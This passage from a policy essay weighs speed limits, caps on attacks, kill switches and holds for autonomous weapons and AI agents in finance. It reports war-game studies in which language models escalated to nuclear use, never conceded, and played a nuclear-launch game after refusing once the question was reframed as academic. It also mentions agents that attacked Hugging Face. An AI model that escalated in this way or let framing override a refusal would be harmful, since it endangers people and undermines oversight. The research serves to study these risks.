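Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow an exchange of fire to the pace of human decisions. The delay would grow with the number of targets. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each would need an hour and 40 minutes for 200 of them, and under that time pressure might start approving whatever the software recommends.

Governments have mostly discussed looser forms of control. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and it should either allow users to deactivate it in time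 or disable itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep the provisions on deactivation and human control of targets.

A weapon can still act at full speed within these restrictions. A drone allowed three attacks in an hour could make all three in the first ten seconds. But it would then have to stop until a person decided what to do next, just as a hard cap on positions would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty program. The limit on attacks would have to cover the whole force as well as each weapon, because 500 such drones could still make 1,500 attacks.

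In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made similar statements, all except Israel and North Korea. These commitments cover only the decision itself. They do not guarantee a leader any particular amount of time to decide, and they allow AI to shape the warnings and options that reach the leader. A president who had six minutes to decide and relied on a briefing written by AI would still count as being in control.

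Communication after an incident slows the response to a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A call helps only if the weapons have stopped firing by the time someone answers, so an incident agreement would work best with a cap on attacks.

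The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants militaries to learn from the circuit breakers that stock markets adopted after the flash crash. A state could install one on its own forces without anyone else's consent, for example by making its drones hold fire after a set number of shots in a minute. However, an enemy that discovered the threshold could provoke the pause and attack during it. A breaker that stopped both sides would need a shared trigger, and rival states have no equivalent of a stock exchange to activate it.

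### The UN talks after November 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Its expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair called the agreed text "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

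The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without ordering the negotiations that countries wanting a treaty had hoped for. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, nevertheless called the outcome a significant step forward.

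Even a binding version of the 2025 draft would do only part of what Altmann and Sauer want. It is mainly meant to make weapons comply with the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit suffering. Limits on duration and area would also help prevent escalation, but the draft has no rule on how close rival swarms can come to each other or whom to call after an accidental attack.

### What happened in the games

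In 2020 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a war game set in a future East Asian confrontation where autonomous systems are widely used. Human players represented countries including the United States, China and Japan. They changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This is the closest any of the games comes to a flash war, but it was a single game, and its designers had to decide how the imaginary weapons would behave.

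In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors let five language models make the decisions in simulated crises. In each run, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each setting ten times. All the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, escalated most severely.

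Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average for each country was 6.37. Adding fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from roughly six across the ten runs to none. Making the model's answers less random cut the average to 3.33. Part of that drop may come from the scoring. It takes 30 of the most peaceful actions to offset one nuclear attack, so a model that chooses erratically will get a high score.

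Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that easily written instructions can change a model's behaviour a lot. However, they tested one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the more peaceful countries achieved their goals. A government also controls only the instructions given to its own models, and its rival may prefer a model that escalates.

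Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three stronger models play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
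|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it played another model. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on Payne's scale, where 125 is a nuclear alert and 1,000 is all-out war. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

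A deadline in this game limits the number of turns without reducing the models' time for each one, so the result is weak evidence about fast decisions. It does matter for the design of a pause, because a losing side that expects a halt to freeze the front line has a reason to strike before the halt begins, as Chinese investors rushed to sell before their market closed.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had already chosen 725 in one game and 950 in the other. The same accident at the level of a nuclear alert would have left a better chance to explain the mistake. But an explanation might not have been enough with these players, since no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

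Jensen and colleagues tested how stable such choices are. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Individual models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 percent of the time.

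This inconsistency is a practical argument for delay. An adviser with time to ask a model the same question five times would often find that its answers varied, but a system that acted on the first reply would leave no time for that check. Faster systems can also make more decisions, which gives a rare answer more chances to appear. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons 2 percent of the time and each choice were independent, the chance of at least one such choice in 50 decisions would be 64 percent. Decisions in a real crisis depend on one another, so the figure only illustrates how small rates add up.

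### What invented stakes can show

The models in these games lose nothing if a city is destroyed, and the rules can make a nuclear attack look sensible. Payne's game still has a winner after a nuclear exchange. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a country called Alpha that competes with Beta over a resource called oranium. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches them. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

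The war games cannot show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They are better at revealing faults that a buyer should test for, such as answers that change with the wording or a refusal ever to concede. People also escalate in war games, so it would help to compare models with them. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated US–China crisis and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since replaced the models tested in all of these studies, so the percentages are less useful than the methods.

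The language-model games also leave out speed, the central feature of a flash war, because they proceed in turns. Nobody has published a version that varies the reaction time while keeping the players and the crisis the same, as Wang and Saxena did for trading agents. The RAND game is the only one that provides evidence about speed, and that evidence is weak.

### The case against slowing down

Some defences have to fire before a person could approve each shot. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 17 seconds if it flies at 900. A crew that needed 20 seconds to approve each shot would be too late to stop the faster missile. As Altmann and Sauer acknowledge, automatic defences against missiles and mortar shells have existed for decades for this reason.

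A slower force may also lose to a faster one in the air or at sea. Human approval needs a radio link, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam. Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare, but he conceded that a less scrupulous rival might force it to go further. The exception for cyber warfare is troubling because conflicts on computer networks have the least physical delay to slow them.

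A state that accepted a limit would have trouble checking that its rival had too. Remotely controlled and autonomous drones can look identical from outside, and Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. Governments are unlikely to let foreigners inspect the code that runs their weapons, and one that did could change the setting back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

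One proposal is to check compliance after an attack. Each weapon would carry a "glass box", a secure record of its sensor data and of every command from its operators. If one state suspected another of an illegal autonomous attack, it could ask for the encrypted record to be sent to an international monitoring body. This might deter routine cheating in peacetime or a small conflict. But a government that was losing a war would have little reason to hand over the record, and in a flash war the record would come too late to prevent the fighting. Rules about where weapons may go would be easier to check, because radar and satellites can detect ships or large drones entering an agreed buffer zone, although they may miss the small drones that make up a swarm.

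### Slowing attack separately from defence

Much of the objection concerns missile interception, which a limit can exempt. If both sides' defences shoot only at incoming missiles and neither side attacks, the defences have nothing to fire at. A false alarm might waste some interceptors without giving the other side's defences a target. Such defences can still kill people by mistake. US Patriot batteries did so in 2003, when they shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, but those errors did not set off a chain of retaliation.

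Automatic counterattack is the dangerous step. Some existing systems already fire at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and attack, and the cyber agents in the SIPRI essay cross that line when they strike back. A workable rule might let machines intercept incoming attacks but require a person's approval before they strike the other side. This would slow the defender's retaliation but not its interception, where a delay of seconds could be fatal. Some attacks would still be hard to counter under this rule, especially a swarm that can be stopped only by destroying the ship or truck that launches it.

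Nuclear decisions have more room for delay, at least for states whose weapons would survive a first strike. A leader with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for confirmation of an attack and still retaliate, while one who relies on missiles in known silos may feel forced to decide before the incoming warheads land. Altmann and Sauer warn that autonomous weapons could help find submarines, which would give leaders who rely on them less time to wait.

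A rule requiring human control over nuclear launch would also depend less on inspection than a ban on autonomous drones would. A government gains little by secretly letting a machine start a nuclear war, and it has its own reasons to prevent an accidental launch. A state would be most tempted to automate launch if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, since an automatic system could retaliate even if they were dead.

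## The objection that limits cost innovation and safety

Critics argue that limits could make society both poorer and less safe. A limit slows every action it covers, every day, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. Some of the actions it slows will themselves prevent accidents. A delay of a few seconds could sink a ship under missile attack, and critics see a similar danger in civilian life. Firms that obey a limit may also lose business to firms that don't, and regulators have to settle its details before anyone knows how people will use the technology.

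### What speed has been worth

The best evidence that automation is beneficial comes from the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then a specialist, the human dealer responsible for a stock, published each new best price by hand. The exchange replaced this step with software that published a new price whenever the waiting orders changed. Trading programs got quicker feedback and became more active. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the change to measure how those programs affected the market.

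The exchange introduced the software to a few stocks at a time, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that had it with stocks that did not yet have it. Spreads narrowed, especially for large companies, and the traders who posted prices lost less to better-informed ones. This is good causal evidence because the exchange's timetable determined when each stock got the software. But stock prices mostly rose during the period studied, and they left open whether the trading programs would help as much in a falling market, when their owners might switch them off.

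A later study partly answers that question. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan examined Nasdaq trading in 2008 and 2009, a period that included the worst of the financial crisis. They found that fast traders as a group tended to trade against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. But averages over whole days can obscure what happens during a half-hour crash like the one in May 2010.

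The gains in 2003 came from automating the publication of prices, which a person had previously done at a keyboard. The later studies of trading races, which concern millionths of a second, found that the extra speed cost investors money. More speed therefore seems to be very valuable at first, but to have little value or even do harm once everyone is fast. A limit that slowed trading by a millisecond might not be expensive, although going back to publishing prices by hand would be.

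Evidence on the gains from AI agents is much weaker. In a Lloyds survey of more than 100 senior leaders in UK finance, 59 percent said AI had improved productivity, up from 32 percent in 2024, according to FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* reports that 73 percent of industry respondents and 56 percent of regulators expect greater efficiency by 2030. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* puts finance among the industries best placed for immediate productivity gains. These are opinions and forecasts about AI in general, and they don't separate the value of an agent's work from the value of its acting immediately.

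How much a delay slows the work depends on that distinction. Suppose an automated purchasing agent contacts 40 suppliers and does in five minutes what would take an employee a day. If only the final order has to wait ten minutes, the company still saves almost all of that time. But if each of the 40 enquiries has to wait ten minutes in turn, the job takes nearly seven hours and most of the time saved is lost.

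A marketplace could also charge for speed instead of capping it. A traveller whose flight was just cancelled would pay a dollar to book another immediately, while someone whose agent is restocking a fridge would wait. A fixed delay would make both wait equally long. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for a regulator who doesn't know what compliance will cost. A charge tends to work better if each extra unit of activity does about the same harm, and a cap if the harm rises steeply beyond some point.

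Cascades have a threshold, because failures can spread widely once each one causes more than one other on average. Everyday congestion worsens more gradually. By Weitzman's reasoning, a marketplace might charge for speed on ordinary days and impose a hard cap only when traffic is heavy enough to spread failures.

### Protection that has to be fast

A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 45 metres in the second and a half a driver takes to react. Automatic emergency braking is designed to save that distance. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator estimated that requiring it on new cars and light trucks would save at least 360 lives a year. A compulsory pause for human approval would remove most of that benefit, much as it would for the relays that disconnect overloaded power lines.

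Breeden argued that banks, their technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms companies all need to install security patches quickly, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who has not installed it. In its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the Bank of England expects advanced AI to help attackers find flaws faster and defenders fix them faster. A speed limit that only defenders obeyed would help attackers. But Breeden also cited the faulty CrowdStrike update as a case where patching itself caused the disruption.

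Staged releases are a reasonable compromise if the wait between stages depends on the threat. A supplier might watch the first group of machines for only a few minutes if criminals are already using the flaw, but could wait a day if nobody outside the company appears to know about it.

The usual answer to this part of the objection is to exempt protective functions. That works well for emergency brakes, but almost any owner of a fast program can call it protective. A stop-loss order protects the investor who places it, but in Wang and Saxena's simulations such orders cut the share price by more than half. A useful test is whether the action removes a danger or passes it to someone else. A patch repairs the machine and a brake slows the car, but a stop-loss order sells the falling shares to another investor.

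Protective devices can activate when they shouldn't. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints that cars had braked for no apparent reason. A false stop endangers the cars behind, but it doesn't make cars elsewhere brake. A power-grid relay that trips needlessly can spread a failure, as some did in the 2003 blackout. Exempting brakes from a delay is therefore safer than exempting every relay. The more tightly a protective device is coupled to other owners' systems, the more testing it should need before it is exempted.

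### A kill switch that stops the payments

Stopping a system can also do harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among bankers, technology executives and academics convened by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Some members worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty AI system might also impede payments across the financial system. The minutes present this as a possible side effect and do not describe an actual case.

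Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to screen 50,000 payments an hour for fraud, and an operator switches the agent off. The bank can let the payments through unscreened, which risks fraud, or hold them until staff have checked them. If it holds them and staff can check 2,000 an hour, a two-hour stoppage leaves 96,000 payments waiting. Some will be wages, and others will be money that recipients need to pay someone else.

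Consortium members also discussed whether AI agents might act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to keep up. An automatic trigger would act sooner, but no one would check which services depended on a system before the trigger stopped it.

A switch with several settings would help. The first setting could stop the agent from starting anything new while letting it finish payments it had already accepted. The next could hand routine payments to a simpler program with fixed rules, and only the last would stop everything. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting record one working group's proposal that firms identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls chosen in advance. The minutes also record a suggestion that agents which drive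 customers' behaviour should face stronger controls, including kill switches.

Breeden, discussing cyberattacks, asked whether finance needs completely separate backup systems or arrangements like those Ukrainian banks made in 2022, which let one institution take over another's basic functions. Either kind of backup would also make a kill switch safer to use. An operator who knows that payments will continue is more likely to use it early. The backups would be expensive, and any estimate of a kill switch's cost should include them.

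### Whether firms that wait lose

Business leaders probably feel the competition part of the objection most directly. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quotes the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, who said agents bring new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace". A bank might see that speed as the reason to buy agents.

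One view at the February meeting of the Bank's consortium was that firms were spending quickly on AI because they expected an advantage from moving first. Other members doubted that this advantage is as large in finance as in technology, and thought that having access to good data and managing it carefully mattered more than deploying quickly.

Some highly competitive firms, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not yet allow AI to make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Their caution suggests that a firm can keep people in charge of trading decisions without falling behind its competitors, at least for now. But this may be true only because their main rivals are equally cautious. If one of them gave an AI agent control and made a lot of money, the others would come under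 pressure to follow.

A rule that applies to all firms addresses that competitive pressure better than voluntary restraint, because a firm does not fall behind rivals that must wait just as long. The argument is weaker across borders, where rivals may face no rule, and weakest in war.

Compliance costs can also distort competition within a country. A monitoring system that costs $500,000 a year takes 5 percent of revenue at a firm with $10 million in sales, but a negligible share at a big bank. Applying limits only to firms above a certain size would spare small firms and newcomers. But consortium members thought small firms were more willing to adopt AI quickly and rely on outside suppliers, and might struggle to develop proper oversight at that pace. If 200 exempt firms all used the same model, they could make the same mistake at the same time. A better approach would be to measure the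 combined activity of all agents that use one model and place the main duty on its supplier.

### Rules written too early

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the US technology policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed that governments allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He argues that nobody can foresee most uses of a new technology, so a rule based on imagined harms also prevents benefits that nobody has imagined, and nobody can complain about losing them. In his view, courts, competition and public pressure can correct many of the harms that do occur.

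Thierer's favourite example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s the US government mostly let online businesses experiment, and they found uses that a licensing board would hardly have anticipated. That history is weaker evidence about cascades. Someone who buys a bad product can sue the seller, but a tenant whose rent payment bounces because three companies' programs interacted may not know whom to sue. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A cascade among AI agents could be catastrophic and irreversible, but the two sides dispute whether it is probable.

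Waiting for proof of harm also makes a technology harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, businesses have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Thierer considers the dilemma a version of the familiar complaint that technology moves faster than law, and one that implies new inventions should be controlled early.

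Collingridge's own remedy was closer to trial and error. He wanted decentralised decisions, small steps, and technologies flexible enough that mistakes would be easy to correct. The same standard can apply to limits. A marketplace can change a ten-minute hold to a two-minute one in an afternoon, and China suspended its stock market circuit breaker after four days. A compute cap built into chips and an international treaty would be much harder to revise. On this point, critics therefore have a stronger case against the compute cap than against the hold.

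British regulators face this dilemma now. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised them for a "wait and see" approach to AI, a charge the Bank of England rejected. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says that it expects the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and that its Financial Policy Committee has requested more work on agents in payments and markets. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, takes a similar middle position, warning against rushing to write rules but calling for faster work on the foundations for safe adoption.

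### How much a limit would touch now

A survey from October 2026 helps show how late it is to act. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the results, which the Bank collected with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

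| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

A limit on the most autonomous agents would have affected about two of these firms. A limit on every agent that can act within fixed rules would have affected nearly half. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as trades or payments within the next year. A hold on payments that agents start would therefore disrupt little existing business at these firms. This weakens the claim that limits would be ruinous, but it also means that there is little current danger for limits to reduce.

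The figures count firms, so they don't measure how many actions the agents take or how much money is involved. They also leave out agents that customers bring to a bank's website. Estimates also depend heavily on definitions. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 percent of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58 percent of all the firms, compared with 2 percent with broad autonomy in the British survey. The two surveys asked different firms different questions, and a law that referred to "autonomous agents" without defining the term could be ambiguous in the same way.

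Signs of the entrenchment that worried Collingridge are already visible. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated highly important, up from 35 percent in 2024, although the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and questions limit such comparisons. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth. A later limit will cost firms more the longer they build on systems they don't understand.

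Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited and wants safeguards to grow with agents' authority. This is a sensible way to time a limit. A regulator could announce now that irreversible payments made by agents will be subject to a short hold, and exempt agents that only give advice. Developers could then plan for the rule before they had much to rebuild.

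Regulators could test the length of the hold in a sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test a product under relaxed rules and with safeguards for customers. An observer at the consortium's June meeting praised Britain's use of sandboxes. But a sandbox that is too small can make a design look safe when it is dangerously prone to cascades at a larger scale. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline rarely caused a crash with 100 DeepSeek agents but usually did with 200. After a trial with 100 agents, regulators would probably have approved a design that failed with 200. Consortium members likewise thought that testing for contagion might require several firms to take part together.

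### A break-even sum

Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on a comparison that is simple to write down. Let c be the average cost of delaying one action and N the number of actions delayed in a year. Let Δp be the amount by which the delay lowers the yearly probability of a serious accident, and L the loss from that accident. The delay is worthwhile on average if

c × N < Δp × L

In an invented example, agents make 200 million purchases a year in a marketplace, and a ten-minute hold costs an average of half a cent per purchase, because most buyers lose nothing and a few miss a bargain. The hold costs $1 million a year in total. If a serious cascade would cost $500 million, the hold breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of one by 0.2 percentage points.

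If the hold halves a risk of 1 in 100 a year, it prevents an average of $2.5 million in losses a year, 2.5 times its cost. If it halves a risk of 1 in 1,000, it prevents only $250,000 a year, a quarter of its cost. Whether the hold is worth its cost depends on the starting risk, which nobody has measured for any real network of AI agents.

Estimating the risk of a cascade from experience alone would take a very long time. The chance of ten years without a cascade is about 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and about 99 percent if it is 1 in 1,000, so a decade without one would hardly favour either estimate. It would take more than 300 years without a cascade to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and the technology would change long before then.

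A narrower rule can make the unknown probability matter less. Suppose the marketplace delays only large or irreversible purchases, which make up 1 percent of the total, or 2 million a year. Each delay costs more, say 5 cents, but the yearly cost falls to $100,000. Suppose also that delaying only these purchases achieves 80 percent of the original reduction in risk.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Average loss prevented if the risk was 1 in 100 | Average loss prevented if the risk was 1 in 1,000 |
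|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every purchase | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Hold only large or irreversible purchases | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

With these figures, the narrower rule is worthwhile at either level of risk, but the 80 percent is another guess. If the risk was 1 in 1,000, the narrower hold would need to keep at least 40 percent of the original reduction to cover its cost. It might keep less than that if the cascade came from millions of small purchases that each looked harmless. A hold on cancellations and refunds could even raise the probability of an accident, in which case the hold would not be worthwhile however large the possible loss.

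The Bank of England already makes a similar comparison when it decides how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. Its committee weighs fewer and milder financial crises against higher borrowing costs, and in December 2025 it lowered its benchmark from about 14 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets to about 13 percent. The committee could draw on a long history of banking crises in many countries, yet academic estimates of the best level still vary. Networks of AI agents have no comparable history, so a regulator would have to guess the first limit and revise it as accidents and near misses occurred.

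## The objection that limits cannot be enforced

Even a limit that the regulator expects to revise has to be enforced. Suppose an AI agent may attempt at most one payment a minute. To enforce this rule, the regulator has to decide what counts as one agent, know when each attempt happens, have power over whoever runs the agent, and keep that person from moving it somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Critics argue that at least one of these steps will fail in almost any system with many owners. Stock exchanges can manage all four fairly well, but nobody reliably manages any of them on the open internet.

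### What counts as one agent

If each agent is limited to one payment attempt a minute, an owner who wants a hundred can run a hundred copies of the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that one specification can produce many running instances, each behaving as a separate agent, and that agents' identities are transient. If a bank suspends an agent, the owner can start an identical one under a new name. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit deters an employee but not an agent, so any penalty has to fall on the owner.

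Counting by owner closes this loophole if the regulator knows who the owners are. US futures regulators had the same problem when they limited how many contracts one trader could hold. They add up the contracts in all the accounts a trader controls, and generally in any account in which the trader has a stake of at least 10 percent, so splitting a position among subsidiaries achieves little. This works because futures brokers verify who holds each account. A website that opens an account for anyone with an e-mail address can't count by owner because it doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person.

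A bank can avoid the problem by counting all attempts to charge each customer's account, whoever or whatever makes them. This works because an owner can copy an agent but not a customer's bank account. A hundred agents charging the same account would share one attempt a minute, and the bank would not need to know how many owners they had. In the washing-machine example, this would have slowed the loop without any help from the agent's developer.

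A limit on each account does not prevent harm caused by many accounts acting together, as when thousands of agents switch to the same energy seller at once. Only the seller or the marketplace can cap the number of agents that switch.

Counting by owner also misses shared-model dependence, the danger that many small firms' agents err together because they run on one AI model. Reid and colleagues see no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. A regulator worried about this danger would have to count by model. The right unit therefore depends on the harm the limit is meant to prevent, and a rule that simply sets limits per agent will probably fail.

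### Clocks and records

To find out who set off a chain of events, investigators need records with synchronized timestamps. EU rules require trading venues that process orders in a millisecond or less to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, while slower venues are allowed a difference of up to a millisecond. Venues must also be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who started it. Breeden's suggestion might require a halt that applies only to AI agents, and such a halt would need similar labels.

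No one on the open internet has a comparable duty. Most computers set their clocks from public time servers and are usually accurate to within tens of milliseconds, but no one checks their accuracy. Suppose a bank declines a payment and an agent retries 20 milliseconds later. If the agent's clock is 50 milliseconds slow, its log will place the second attempt 30 milliseconds before the refusal that caused it. An investigator would see two unrelated attempts instead of a loop.

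Clock error matters less when the required delay is longer. An error of 50 milliseconds makes it impossible to check a 350-microsecond speed bump but is trivial for a ten-minute hold. Ordinary clocks are accurate enough to check delays of minutes, which also looked more useful against crashes.

The lack of shared records is a bigger obstacle. When two strangers' agents deal with each other, usually neither owner has to keep a matching log or show it to anyone. Even complete logs may not identify a culprit, because some failures have no single point of origin, as Reid and colleagues note. The washing-machine purchase was one such failure.

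### Who can reach the operator

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can impose any limit. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that most used agents for internal work or gave them tightly restricted roles with customers. Few deliberately connected agents with one another. A large share of current use may therefore be in the tier where limits are easiest to enforce. However, an organisation that can stop its agents may not do so in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for days all belonged to OpenAI.

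*Federated governance* covers agents from several organisations in a shared environment with agreed rules. No member can switch off another member's agent, but the environment's operator can require a delay or a cap as a condition of entry and expel members who ignore it. Stock exchanges work in much the same way.

*Open environments* have no central authority. Reid and colleagues say that agents there should distrust one another by default, and that each organisation has to contain and verify its own dealings. This tier is hard to avoid because consumers can install open-ended agents such as OpenClaw without a compliance department's approval, and these agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. A bank that has never joined an agent marketplace may still have to deal with them.

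A bank can refuse to let outside agents move money. The US banks that did this acted without knowing who had built the agents or asking anyone's permission. But refusal protects only the bank's own accounts. Agents from two carelessly run websites can still trigger each other in a loop that no third party has the power to break.

An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents. A regulator could therefore allow certain actions, such as large payments, only in tiers where a named body can stop them. That would leave the open tier unregulated but reduce the damage agents could do there.

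### Moving elsewhere

TSX Alpha lost more than two-thirds of its market share in the week after it added a delay and changed its fees. Sweden's tax on share trading provides a longer test of how easily activity moves. Sweden began taxing trades through Swedish brokers in 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market* (Steven Umlauf, 1993) found that 60 percent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

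Britain charges a 0.5 percent tax when someone buys shares in a British company, wherever the buyer and the broker are, and the buyer generally cannot register as the owner without paying it. Some investors avoid the tax with derivatives, contracts that track a share's price without transferring the share. But the tax has survived for decades and still raises billions of pounds a year. The Swedish tax was easier to avoid because it depended on where people traded, which they could quickly change, rather than on which company's shares they bought.

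A limit on agents could follow the British pattern by requiring British banks to hold large payments that agents start. If the rule applied to servers in Britain instead, owners would rent servers in another country. A rule for banks would cover agents anywhere in the world that tried to make large payments from British accounts. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign providers whose systems are sold in the EU or produce output for use there, but collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no European assets would be harder.

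This approach fails where no intermediary checks what agents do. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet directly, with no bank to hold the payment, and it can send a file or a malicious instruction without going through any institution that has a duty to check it.

### A ceiling that rises by itself

A compute cap raises a different problem, because it can stop achieving its purpose even if developers obey it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years a fixed cap of C operations permits capabilities that would originally have required C × gᵗ operations.

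*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes this kind of estimate by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on the computation used to train them. It then estimates statistically how much of the gain came from extra computation and how much from better software.

This is what a sixfold rate would do to the cap of 10²⁷ operations that Aguirre proposes:

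| Years after the cap starts | What an unchanged cap permits, in year-zero terms | Cap needed to keep capability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
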